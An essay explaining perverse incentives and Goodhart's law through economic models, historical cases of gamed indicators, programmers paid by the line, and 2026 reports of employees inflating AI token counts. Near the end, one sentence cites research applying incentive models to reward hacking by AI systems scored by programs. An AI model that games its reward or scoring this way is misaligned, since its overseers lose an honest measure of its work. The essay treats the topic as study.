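# Perverse incentives from paying on a proxy: bloated code, harmful budget cuts and grade inflation

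## Paying for a measure instead of the goal

A perverse incentive is a reward that works against the purpose of whoever offers it. It tends to arise when that purpose is hard to measure but something close to it is easy to count, so pay or promotion depends on the count.

A programmer paid for each line of code earns five times as much for solving a problem in two hundred lines as in forty, although the longer version runs no better and takes the next programmer longer to understand. A manager whose bonus depends on how much he saves can cancel the maintenance on a machine. The saving appears in this year's accounts, but the breakdown comes in a later year, perhaps under another manager. A university that promotes teachers on their students' ratings gives them a reason to mark generously, since students with high marks may well rate the course more kindly, even if they have learned no more.

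The *goal* is what the person or body setting the reward wants, such as working software, long-run profit or learning. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity they reward instead. Economists call whoever sets the reward the *principal*, and whoever does the work and responds to the reward the *agent*. An *evaluator* is someone paid to judge other people's work, such as a teacher, an auditor or a rater of AI output. The teacher in the example is both an agent of the university and an evaluator of the students, so his response to the ratings affects people outside the arrangement, such as an employer reading a transcript.

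An agent can raise a proxy in several ways, and the differences between them matter a good deal. The programmer may spend her week on new code and put off testing, or deleting old code, because neither adds lines. This is *distortion*, a shift of real effort towards what the proxy counts and away from what it leaves out, though the new code may be good. If she stretches forty lines to two hundred, she is *gaming*, which means raising the proxy without advancing the goal. If she reports lines she never wrote, that is *falsification*, which means giving an untrue value for the proxy. An auditor who recounts the lines will catch the falsification but not the padding, because the padded count is correct. Some acts fit two of these terms. The teacher's generous mark is gaming with respect to his rating, but it is also a proxy for what the student can do, and as a record of that it is close to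 false.

### Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell

The management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* in 1975 and updated it twenty years later (Kerr, 1995). He starts from a claim he considers hardly controversial, that people, like rats and monkeys, find out which activities are rewarded and then do ("or at least pretend to do") those things, often to the near exclusion of everything else. The folly in the title is that of the principal, who sets the rewards. In one of Kerr's examples, society hopes that professors will teach well but rewards them for research and publication. One cause he lists is a fascination with "objective" criteria, which leads managers to reward whatever they can count.

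Two later replies limit what one can take from Kerr. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) argues that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so they may deliberately reward one and appeal for the other. A police chief might reward arrests, ask for patience with drunks, and want some of each. This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that an outsider who sees a reward for A and hears talk of B cannot assume that B was the goal. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) accepts that the folly exists but doubts the cure. Kerr had urged organisations to align their rewards with the behaviour they wanted. According to the paper, writers on accounting then reduced that advice to incentive pay, as if measuring A and paying for it were enough to get it.

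The remark by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, also dates from 1975, and it came out of a much narrower problem. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money stock to control inflation, and each tended to choose whichever measure of money had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. Britain had changed its system of monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. In his account, reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have loosened them somewhat anyway, but says the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had picked as targets. So he told a conference in Sydney that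 "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

Goodhart meant his remark as a throwaway line, based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's worked-out argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relationship estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. One possible weakness in Goodhart's observation is that the banks had chosen the relationships with the best record. Some of any good record is luck, so those relationships were likely to weaken the most even if no banker or depositor changed anything. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists this statistical effect as one of several distinct failures now called Goodhart's law.

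The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin on accountability, and McIntyre (2000) describes her version as the more succinct and more general one. Her example was examination results. The more everyone expects a student to get a 2.1, the second-highest class of British degree, the less a 2.1 distinguishes one student from another.

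The two sentences make different claims. Goodhart was writing about the relationship between money and national income. Statisticians could still measure the money stock as accurately as before, but it was no longer a useful guide. Strathern was writing about a single measure that becomes a worse measure, and her sentence lacks Goodhart's qualification, "tend to". Later paraphrases drop the target altogether and make claims that Goodhart did not. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, says that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, and McIntyre likens the law to the uncertainty principle in physics. The short versions also omit Goodhart's point that the principal can end up with a stake in the proxy, because an authority with a target often wants to be able to claim success and so may ignore manipulation of the outcome by the people it regulates.

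Donald Campbell, a social psychologist, came to this problem by studying whether government programmes work. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) in Hungary in 1974. The paper states two "pessimistic laws" about social indicators, which he claimed for at least the United States. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines these indicators as statistics that can stand in for something not directly measurable. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, Campbell argued, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort and corrupt the social process it is meant to monitor. He therefore separates damage to the indicator from damage to the work, whereas Goodhart covered only the first.

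Campbell's best comparison is between votes and the census in Chicago. Voting there had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right. Jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the local census figures for political decisions. If measurement alone changed behaviour, as in the glossary definition, the census figures should have become unreliable too.

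Campbell described the rest of his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", though he took it seriously. His example of distortion was employment offices that rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. His example of gaming was in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test and taught the answers to specific questions on it. Police departments under pressure over their clearance rate (the share of crimes they solve) falsified it by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving them. Campbell reports a worse form of falsification from a study by Jerome Skolnick. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries. The police then counted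 those as solved, and Skolnick believed that many of the confessions were untrue.

### Four things a case must show

A case counts as a perverse incentive only if someone had a stake in the proxy, behaviour changed because of that stake, the proxy moved in the rewarded direction (down, for a waiting time), and the goal suffered. Without the stake, the proxy is only a poor measure. If the reward didn't change anyone's behaviour, the figures moved by chance or for some other reason. If the proxy didn't move in the rewarded direction, the incentive simply didn't work.

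Harm to the goal is the hardest of these to establish, partly because it depends on the comparison. A firm that pays by the line may get a lot of padding and still end up with more working software than it got for a flat salary, if its programmers used to do very little. The reward would then be wasteful but not perverse. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, describe recent mathematical work that distinguishes cases where pushing up a proxy helps the intended goal from cases where it does harm. Strathern's sentence does not make this distinction, though a measure can stop being a good measure while the thing it measured stays the same or even improves.

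A rise in top university degrees may reflect lower standards, better teaching or better-prepared students. To account for this, England's regulator, the Office for Students, compares the rise with what students' entry qualifications would predict. HEPI's *Why we should continue to measure ‘grade inflation’* (2024) objects that this is like judging a hospital by its patients' health on admission, because it leaves no room for the university to have added anything. The objection has force, because a gap between actual and predicted grades is a reason to investigate further but cannot by itself distinguish generous marking from good teaching.

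Some famous stories contain surprisingly little evidence on the four requirements. The Texarkana contractors clearly had a stake and changed what they did, and an outside evaluator uncovered it. But Campbell gives no scores and doesn't compare what these pupils learned with what they would have learned in ordinary lessons. He also repeats the well-known case of Soviet nails, from the literature on industrial planning, in which a factory with a target by weight makes only the largest nails and one with a target by number makes only the smallest. He says that such targets led to too much of what nobody needed and too little of what people did need. As he tells it, the story has all four parts, but he names no factory and gives no output figures, so the reader has to take it on trust.

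Campbell claims more about the Vietnam war, with less evidence. The American military introduced the "body count" as a cautious, checkable estimate of enemy losses, then began to judge units by it, which gave officers a stake in the count. Campbell presents the My Lai massacre as a lieutenant's attempt to get bodies for the weekly report, but offers no evidence that this was the man's motive. His remarks on President Nixon's crackdown on crime are better supported, because he can cite several studies for the claim that its main effect was on the crime figures, through under-recording and downgrading offences to less serious classes. Even here the harm to the goal is uncertain, because the streets may have been as safe as before and the public only worse informed about them.

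Newer anecdotes have the same gaps. Young (2025), in *Goodhart's law or duck shoving*, describes a surgical department with a six-month limit on waiting. As the limit approaches, the department sends patients back to the specialist for reassessment, which restarts the clock and lets the department meet its target without operating on them. This is a clear example of gaming, but it leaves open how many patients were sent back and whether the same limit led to earlier surgery for others.

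These stories often describe how people responded to a proxy without showing whether the goal suffered. Principals reward a proxy because they cannot easily measure the goal, and anyone who later wants to show that the goal suffered faces the same difficulty, usually with less money and worse access. The behaviour is easy to see and often funny, so people write about that instead. The stories are also a biased sample, because few people retell the story of a bonus that worked.

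### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence on perverse incentives bear on different parts of the test. A *model* is a set of assumptions about what people want and can do, from which an economist works out the consequences. It can show that a reward would harm the goal under stated conditions, but not that those conditions hold anywhere. For instance, in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) imagine a statistician who fits a formula to honest past data and then applies it to people who can alter their own figures at a cost. They can calculate the resulting prediction error, which is larger where altering the figures costs less. A statistician who foresees this can correct for it, but people still alter their figures, at their own expense and to no effect. Finding out how much of this happens in real lending or insurance requires other methods.

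A *case report* is an account of what happened in one organisation, written by a participant, a journalist or an investigator. It can show that a kind of behaviour exists and how people went about it, but not how common it is or what would have happened without the reward. *Surveys* ask many people what they do or would do. They give some idea of how widespread a practice is, provided people are candid and know their own conduct. *Company or activity data* are records an organisation already keeps, such as accounts, grades or logs of code. They show when the proxy moved and by how much, but rarely why. Because these records often consist of the proxy itself, padding is hard to tell apart from real output.

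Campbell thought that observation of this sort, whether in words or in numbers, would always leave causes uncertain, because the people a programme reaches differ from those it does not. A *natural experiment* partly solves this problem. It is a change, made for other reasons, that affects some people and not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. In the early 2000s, for example, the English health service tied rewards and sanctions to published star ratings, while Scotland and Wales did not. Such a comparison can show that the reward caused the difference in results if the groups were otherwise alike, which researchers can argue for but not guarantee.

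In a *randomised experiment*, chance decides who gets the reward, so a difference between the groups too large to be luck must come from the reward. This establishes the cause only for the people, task and period studied. A stronger reward or a longer job might have a different effect, and the experiment shows the effect on the goal only if the researchers measured the goal separately. Campbell wanted far more randomisation than administrators would allow, but he warned that the groups no longer match once people drop out. He also wanted a narrative history beside every set of figures. When the accounts of staff and clients contradicted the numbers, he thought researchers should doubt the numbers until they understood why.

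An *AI training experiment* is the newest kind of evidence. Researchers train an AI system on a measured reward and separately score its outputs against the goal, or the best available stand-in for it. They can track how the two scores diverge during training, and they can repeat the training with a single thing changed, which no employer can do with a workforce. The results hold for that system and training method, but they are weak evidence about a programmer with a salary, colleagues and a reputation.

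## What economic models predict

Until about 1990, the standard economic model of incentive pay did not include a proxy. In the model, an agent's effort and luck determine the output, which the principal observes and pays for. The only difficulty is risk. An agent whose whole income depends on output has a strong incentive to work hard but also bears all the bad luck, and a cautious person wants extra pay for that. The best contract therefore gives the agent a share of the output, and a smaller share where luck plays a larger part. Because output is both what the principal wants and what the principal pays for, the model cannot represent rewarding A while hoping for B, the problem named in the title of Kerr's paper. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, confesses to "continuing embarrassment" about this limitation.

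The model also did not explain why employment contracts very often specify a fixed wage, since it gave firms a reason to tie pay to results almost wherever they could measure them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by assuming that most jobs have several parts and that the employer can measure only some of them. Economists call this *multitasking*. A reward then affects which parts of the job people attend to, as well as how hard they work.

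### Two tasks, one of them measured

One of their examples is a teacher who puts an amount of effort a₁ into basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and a₂ into higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The school pays her a fixed sum plus b for each point on the test, so b is the *incentive strength*, or how much her reward rises for each extra unit of the proxy. Effort tires her and takes up her evenings, and the model expresses this burden as an amount of money.

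The teacher works on basic skills until the burden of a little more effort equals the b it earns. Teaching higher-order thinking earns her nothing, so she stops when any more of it would be a burden. She may still teach a fair amount of it, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some work.

The important assumption is that effort on one task makes the other harder. A teacher who has spent the evening marking practice tests finds it harder to prepare a debate as well. If the school raises b, the reward for basic skills, she works more on those skills. Preparing debates then becomes a burden, and she cuts back until it no longer is, even though the school did nothing to make debates less attractive.

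How much she cuts back depends on two features of her costs. Let C₁₂ be the amount by which an extra unit of basic-skills effort raises the cost of the next unit of higher-order effort, and C₂₂ the amount by which an extra unit of higher-order effort raises it. For each unit she adds to the first task, she withdraws C₁₂/C₂₂ units from the second. As long as she does some of both, the best reward is

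b = (V₁ − V₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where V₁ and V₂ are what an extra unit of each kind of effort is worth to the school. The top line is the value of one more unit of basic-skills teaching minus the value of the other teaching it displaces. The bottom line deals with risk: r is the teacher's dislike of it, σ² is the size of the random error in the test, and the last bracket (in which C₁₁ is the rise in the cost of basic-skills effort as she does more of it) is how far b must rise to get one more unit of that effort from her.

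Suppose risk does not matter, so the denominator is 1, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of higher-order teaching. If an hour of either is worth 1 to the school, the best b is 0.5, half what it would be if teaching basic skills displaced nothing. If an hour of higher-order teaching is worth 2 instead, the best b is zero. If it is worth 3, the best b is negative, and the school should in theory fine the teacher for good scores. She could avoid the fine by letting the scores slip, without losing anything herself. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this possibility to construct cases where it is best not to reward a desirable activity at all.

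A more accurate test would not help in those cases, because accuracy affects only the denominator of the formula. The school would need a way to measure the other task or to stop the two tasks from competing. This goes against a common instinct about bad incentives, which is to keep the reward and measure the rewarded task more accurately.

Work on basic skills may make higher-order teaching easier rather than compete with it. In that case C₁₂ is negative, and a reward for test scores raises both kinds of effort. The best reward is then stronger than it would be for basic skills alone. The formula therefore cannot settle a dispute over paying teachers by results without evidence of how the two kinds of teaching affect each other.

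### When a flat wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a starker result for a contractor remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or quality of advice. They assume that he divides his attention between speed and care, and that an hour of either tires him equally. They also assume that he will do a certain total amount of work without a bonus, and that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if he gives no attention to the qualities that can't be measured.

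On a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work and to divide it between speed and quality as the homeowner asks. Even a small bonus for speed makes him put all his attention into speed, because both kinds of work tire him equally and only one earns anything. The job then becomes worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if finishing on time is easy to measure and the contractor doesn't mind risk.

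The result holds for a bonus "however small" only because of the model's assumptions. A real builder who takes some pride in his joints would not abandon them for a pound. If he has even a mild preference about how to divide his time, a small bonus shifts his effort only a little, and whether it helps depends on how much other work the measured work displaces. The other two assumptions also matter, because the flat wage would buy nothing if he did no work without a bonus, and a large enough bonus might beat the flat wage if a hurried job still had some value.

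As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that clauses rewarding timely completion are common in commercial construction but surprisingly rare in home remodelling, where delays are frequent and can be very disruptive. They attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and check quality. That is plausible, but they also mention another possible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would void the deadline. The model was built to explain such patterns, so the fit is encouraging but is far from a real test of the model.

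### A proxy that points in the wrong direction

In the teacher's case, the test may measure basic skills well, and the damage comes from tasks competing for her attention. George Baker studied the case where the proxy and the goal respond differently to the same effort. His *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that a contract based on something other than the principal's objective will not in general produce the ideal effort, even from an agent who doesn't mind risk. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) described any performance measure by how much it distorts effort and how much risk it brings. Gibbons gives a short version with two tasks and no aversion to risk.

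The agent again chooses a₁ and a₂. Apart from luck, which averages out, the quantities are:

- value to the principal: f₁a₁ + f₂a₂
- proxy: g₁a₁ + g₂a₂
- cost of effort to the agent: (a₁² + a₂²)/2
- pay: a fixed sum plus b times the proxy

An extra unit of the first kind of effort raises her pay by b × g₁ and, at level a₁, costs her a₁. She therefore stops where the two are equal, at a₁ = b × g₁. Likewise, a₂ = b × g₂. The f's, which represent what the principal values, affect her effort only through the choice of b.

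Pay only moves money from one party to the other, so the *surplus* they have to share is value minus the cost of effort. Putting her choices into it gives

surplus = b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − b²(g₁² + g₂²)/2

The surplus rises with b at first, then falls, because value grows in proportion to b and cost in proportion to b². It peaks at b = f·g/|g|², where f·g = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g|² = g₁² + g₂². It returns to zero at twice that b, and any larger b makes the scheme worse than no incentive.

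Someone who both did the work and owned the result would choose the ideal effort, a₁ = f₁ and a₂ = f₂, which gives a surplus of |f|²/2. The best attainable surplus, as a fraction of this ideal, is (f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²). This equals cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g drawn as arrows on a graph with one axis for each task. By changing b, the principal can change how far the agent goes along g but cannot turn her towards f. If the arrows point in the same direction, the right b yields the whole ideal surplus. At 45 degrees it yields half, and at a right angle it yields nothing.

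The length of g, unlike its direction, does no harm. If a firm counts characters instead of lines and every figure becomes forty times as large, dividing b by forty leaves the programmer's behavior unchanged.

### The programmer paid by the line

Let task 1 be writing useful code and task 2 be simplifying it. A negative amount of task 2 means that the programmer adds needless code. Both tasks are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1). The firm pays on a line count, which rises by 1 for each unit of useful code and falls by 0.5 for each unit of simplification, so g = (1, −0.5). Then f·g is 0.5, |g|² is 1.25, and the best b is 0.4.

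| b | Useful code | Simplifying | Proxy | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Ideal effort | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Even the best reward yields only a tenth of the ideal surplus, because the arrows are about 72 degrees apart. A sensible manager might choose a b of 1, which pays the programmer exactly what a unit of useful code is worth. That would be the right reward if the programmer could not pad her code, but because she can, it does worse than paying nothing per line, even as the proxy reaches its highest value in the table.

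The proxy is 0.5 under both the best reward and ideal effort, but the surplus is ten times as large under ideal effort. A manager who looked only at the count could not tell a programmer who writes a little code and pads it from one who writes a lot and then simplifies it.

The value of the software keeps rising with b, from 0.2 to 0.5 at b = 1. The firm then has better software than it would with no incentive, but it must pay the programmer at least 0.625 to compensate her for her effort, which is more than the software is worth. The incentive is therefore perverse if the goal is profit, but only wasteful if the goal is working software. The software itself gets worse only if the angle exceeds 90 degrees. That would happen if each unit of needless code added 1.5 to the count instead of 0.5, because the programmer would then add so much of it that any positive b would lower the value.

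In this model the programmer does nothing when b is zero, whereas real programmers on a salary do some work. If she would do a certain amount of each task anyway, and her cost depends on how far she departs from that, every surplus in the table rises by the same amount, so the critical values of 0.4 and 0.8 don't change.

A more serious limitation, which Gibbons points out, is that this cost function does not let tasks compete for a worker's attention. If a line count ignored simplification, with g = (1, 0), the programmer would put as much effort into simplifying code as before, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher would cut back on the unmeasured task. The two models describe separate sources of harm, and a real job may well have both.

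Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying that a good performance measure responds to a worker's actions in the same way as the goal does. A proxy that has followed the goal in the past, like those the central banks chose, may have done so only because the same luck affected both. For example, a company's earnings and its share price both rise in a boom, but earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid on earnings may neglect the long run. Similarly, lines of code and the value of software might both be higher in busy years, but the angle between them depends on how each responds to the programmer's effort.

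### Thresholds, time horizons and ratchets

In both models, each extra unit earns the same amount and the agent chooses her effort once. Without these assumptions, a reward can go wrong in other ways too.

Many bonuses are paid only for reaching a threshold. A salesman with a quota of a hundred orders by December earns nothing extra for the hundred-and-first, so if he reaches the quota in October he has a reason to stop, or to hold new orders back until January. A colleague with sixty orders in late November may give up, while one with ninety-five may offer foolish discounts to get the last five. Effort is therefore concentrated near the threshold, and many results fall just above it and few just below. An extra order is worth far more to the salesman with ninety-five than to the average salesman, so a scheme whose incentives look mild on average can give some people incentives well above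 the level at which they do harm.

Gibbons recalls a proof by the economist James Mirrlees that a contract paying a high wage for results above a cut-off and a low wage for results below it could come close to the ideal, provided the agent acts only once, before knowing the result. But an agent who works day by day and can see the running total stops when it reaches the cut-off. Gibbons cites several studies of sales quotas, and of bonus plans with floors and ceilings, whose findings are consistent with this.

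A manager may gain from cancelling maintenance because she may have left before the machine breaks down. Suppose she earns a tenth of whatever she adds to profit each year, and the cut saves £100,000 now but leads to a £150,000 breakdown in three years. The cut earns her £10,000 now and costs her £15,000 later if she is still in the job. Ignoring interest, she expects to gain overall if she thinks the chance of still being there is below two-thirds. The firm loses a net £50,000 whether or not she stays.

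Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze a similar problem in terms of who owns the equipment. An employee can put effort into this year's output or into maintaining the machine she uses. The accounts don't show neglect, because accountants usually depreciate a machine on a fixed schedule from its original price. If both kinds of effort are valuable and compete fully for her attention, the best contract for an employee is a fixed wage. A contractor who owns the machine can safely have strong incentives to produce, because she bears the loss if she ruins it.

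They compare this with fast-food chains, where a franchisee paid a royalty of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. The jobs are similar, but the incentives differ sharply. This fits the theory, although the theory compares owners of an asset with non-owners, and a manager who expects to move on in two years is only roughly like someone who never owned it.

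A ratchet has the opposite effect and makes the agent hold back. Suppose the firm sets each year's target at last year's result and pays b for each unit above it. An extra unit this year earns the agent b now but raises next year's target by one unit, which lowers next year's pay by b. She gains nothing from the extra unit unless this is her last year. The proxy may therefore hardly move, and a ratchet on its own produces a weak incentive more than a perverse one.

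Paying on a proxy becomes perverse when people spend money or effort on moving results from one year to another. Gibbons quotes an account of the food company H.J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when shipments were made and by prepaying for services, at some cost to the firm. Prepaying in a good year makes sense under such a rule because it lowers that year's earnings, and therefore the next year's target, and leaves fewer bills for the next year.

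A manager in her last year has no reason to hold back her results to avoid a higher target the next year, and she can leave any later harm to her successor. Short tenures therefore weaken the ratchet effect but worsen the horizon problem.

### The size and direction of the effect

None of this theory predicts how large the loss will be. In the programmer's case, the best share of the ideal surplus is 10 per cent if simplifying a unit of code lowers the count by 0.5, 50 per cent if the count ignores simplification, and 90 per cent if a better proxy adds 0.5 for it. All three proxies might look reasonable. To calculate the share, the firm would have to know f, the effect of each kind of effort on a goal that it cannot easily measure. It may know more about g, the effect on the proxy, particularly in AI training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026)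 applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to the programs that score an AI system's outputs.

The theory also allows for measured pay to help. In Baker's model, the best b is never worse than no incentive, and any positive b below twice the best one is an improvement. Gibbons describes a car windscreen company, studied by the economist Edward Lazear, that switched from salaries to piece rates (a payment for each unit). Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new pay attracted and kept faster workers. Gibbons interprets such cases as exceptions that prove Kerr's rule, which is a little too convenient because it lets any exception count as support for the rule. His better argument is that fitting windscreens is a narrow job and easy to monitor, which in the model means that f and g are close together.

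*Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) lists earlier studies with conflicting results. Three found about the same quality under piece rates as under flat wages, while others found that quantity rose but quality fell. The paper suggests that evidence of this trade-off may be hard to get because researchers need good data on quality, and where such data exist, managers can probably get them too and make pay depend on quality. The workplaces that are easiest to study may therefore be those where the problem is least serious.

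Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also offer a model in which a piece rate can improve both quantity and quality. If workers know how closely the employer checks their work, the model predicts the usual fall in quality. If they don't know, they can take the offer of a piece rate as a sign that the employer is vigilant, and so work more carefully as well as faster. This requires that employers who can count output cheaply can also detect bad work cheaply, and the researchers acknowledge that other outcomes are possible under the same assumptions. Economists have had to test which happens by paying factory workers in different ways.

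## Lines of code, tokens and pull requests in software firms

The programmer in the last section, who pads her code because her firm pays by the line, comes from a model, but programmers tell similar stories. The best known concerns OS/2, an operating system that IBM designed in the 1980s and asked Microsoft to write. In the television documentary *Triumph of the Nerds*, Steve Ballmer, then a Microsoft executive, said that IBM had "a religion" of counting K-LOCs, or thousands of lines of code, and wanted to apply it to "how we got paid" (PBS, *The Television Program Transcripts*). Microsoft objected that a developer with a good idea might need 4,000 lines for something that would otherwise take 20,000, and asked why it should earn less for smaller and faster software.

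In this story, IBM would have paid Microsoft as a firm, and Ballmer describes what IBM wanted, which may differ from what the contract said. Some support for a stronger version comes from a question-and-answer site, where Christian asked in 2015 whether anyone had really paid programmers by the line. The reply quoted an Ars Technica article saying that IBM insisted on paying Microsoft its standard contractor rates, calculated per thousand lines.

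Even so, Ballmer doesn't claim that Microsoft padded its code. The same reply quotes a Wikipedia article in which IBM's developers complain that Microsoft's code is too terse, while Microsoft's complain that IBM's is bloated. If the payment had led Microsoft to write more code than it needed, one would expect the opposite complaints. OS/2 did not succeed, but Jim Cannavino, who took over IBM's PC division in 1989, blames the firms' management of it and contracts that gave Microsoft most of the control. Of the four things a case must show, this one shows a probable stake and little else. The account also comes from one side of a commercial dispute.

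*Re: Job Accounting* (Hall, 1999), a message to a mailing list, gives a much better example. Hall had worked for a company half funded by IBM, and IBM staff complained that its code base was too small. The programmers stuffed the source code with functions that nothing would ever call, and a month or so later the company told IBM that it had miscalculated the size. IBM's people were happier. The company had gamed the count by padding the code, then lied about why the count had risen. Hall doesn't mention pay, though a firm has an obvious reason to please whoever provides half its funds. The harm is less clear, because dead functions are a nuisance to anyone who maintains the program later, but the program presumably worked as well as before.

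### Programmers who deleted code

Other stories concern employees who shortened a program and scored badly for it at their annual review. In an exchange among Unix veterans that Dan C. (2022) joined, Rob Pike recalled that Tom Cargill once left Bell Labs Research for a year to work in development. Cargill found a subsystem that was almost redundant, spent a few months making it completely redundant, and deleted 15,000 lines. His colleagues, who kept the code in binders, loved him for removing one from every shelf. At his performance review he learned that management measured productivity in lines of code, and that his productivity and his whole group's were therefore negative. Marc Donner told of another programmer who got the lowest possible score for a net reduction of 480,000 lines.

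Cargill learned of the measure only at the review, so it cannot have influenced his earlier work, which reduced the line count. His case shows a bad measure, but it would show a perverse incentive only if he or his colleagues had then stopped deleting code, and Pike says only that Cargill went back to Research. A comment under Christian's question comes closer to showing such an incentive. Its writer, who worked at IBM in the mid-1990s, says the company reprimanded teams for shrinking their code while optimising it or preparing it for the year 2000. A team reprimanded once would have reason to expect the same after its next deletion, although the commenter doesn't say whether any team changed its behaviour.

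In early 1982 Apple wanted to ship the software for its Lisa computer within six months. Andy Hertzfeld recalls in MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012) that some managers devised a form for each engineer to submit every Friday, with a field for the number of lines written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of QuickDraw, the graphics code, making it six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered −2000. In the version on Software Engineering Stack Exchange, the managers stopped asking him for the form a few weeks later. Neither version mentions money, so it is doubtful that he had anything at stake. The case fails the rest of the test because he did what he would have done anyway, the count fell and the software improved. It suggests that a count with no consequences does little harm, at least to an engineer secure enough to make fun of it.

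Examples of individual programmers being paid directly by the line are hard to find. The reply to Christian's question described payments only to a company. One participant added only that Microsoft's programmers owned part of the firm at the time, which gave some of them an indirect interest in those payments. The closest example comes from a discussion that began when pdkl95 quoted Ballmer. Another programmer recalled that a former employer "had in the past" paid contractors by line count, and said that they copied and pasted the same block of code instead of writing one function and calling it repeatedly. This is what the theory predicts, but he seems to have heard about it afterwards, and he doesn't name the firm. Someone else had seen contractors declare every integer from 1 to 1,000 on its own line, but didn't say how they were paid.

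### Dijkstra on "lines spent"

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1988) argues that people wrongly regard programs as devices like any other, and programmers as the craftsmen who manufacture them. That view leads easily to measuring output in lines per month. Dijkstra notes that this measure is costly "because it encourages the writing of insipid code", but he does not pursue the incentive. He sees a program as a kind of formula that someone has to derive by manipulating symbols. If lines are counted, he argues, they should be counted as "lines spent", and the usual practice books them "on the wrong side of the ledger".

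This argument is persuasive when two programs do the same job, but less so when they do different jobs, because software with more functions normally needs more code. A firm also could not simply pay for shorter code instead, because short code can be harder to maintain. One participant in the discussion that pdkl95 began would rather have his team maintain 1,000 lines of JavaScript than 50 of Brainfuck, a language notorious for being almost unreadable.

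The ploeh blog (2025) applied Dijkstra's argument to programming with AI. Its author wrote that most of the software industry was again equating productivity with the ability to produce a lot of code quickly, and predicted that some people would be unpleasantly surprised within a couple of years. By 2025, some firms had started counting something even further removed from working software.

### Tokenmaxxing

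AI models process text in units called tokens. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters and that one or two sentences are about thirty tokens. Firms pay for tokens, so a token count measures an input, like a builder's bill for bricks. In the spring of 2026, journalists reported that employees of several large technology companies were deliberately inflating their token counts, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing".

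Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, describes the most famous case, a leaderboard named "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's model Claude. It tracked the token use of more than 85,000 of the employee's colleagues, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Within 30 days the total passed 60 trillion tokens. The leading user averaged 281 billion, or more than 100,000 a second around the clock. No one can read that fast, so most of that user's tokens must have come from software agents working unattended.

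Munis estimates that this one person could have cost Meta over $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely suggests a bill for the whole company of $900 million at list prices, or perhaps over $100 million after discounts. At Munis's price, it would be about $300 million. These estimates differ by up to a factor of nine, and it is not known how much of the spending produced nothing useful.

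Engineers at Meta told Gergely that many developers were running an agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result. They said that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, which colleagues could see by opening the prompts. One also mentioned outages that seemed to be caused by careless AI-written code. The outages matter most in judging harm, because they damage the product as well as the budget. But their cause is one engineer's impression, and people can write careless code with AI without caring about a leaderboard.

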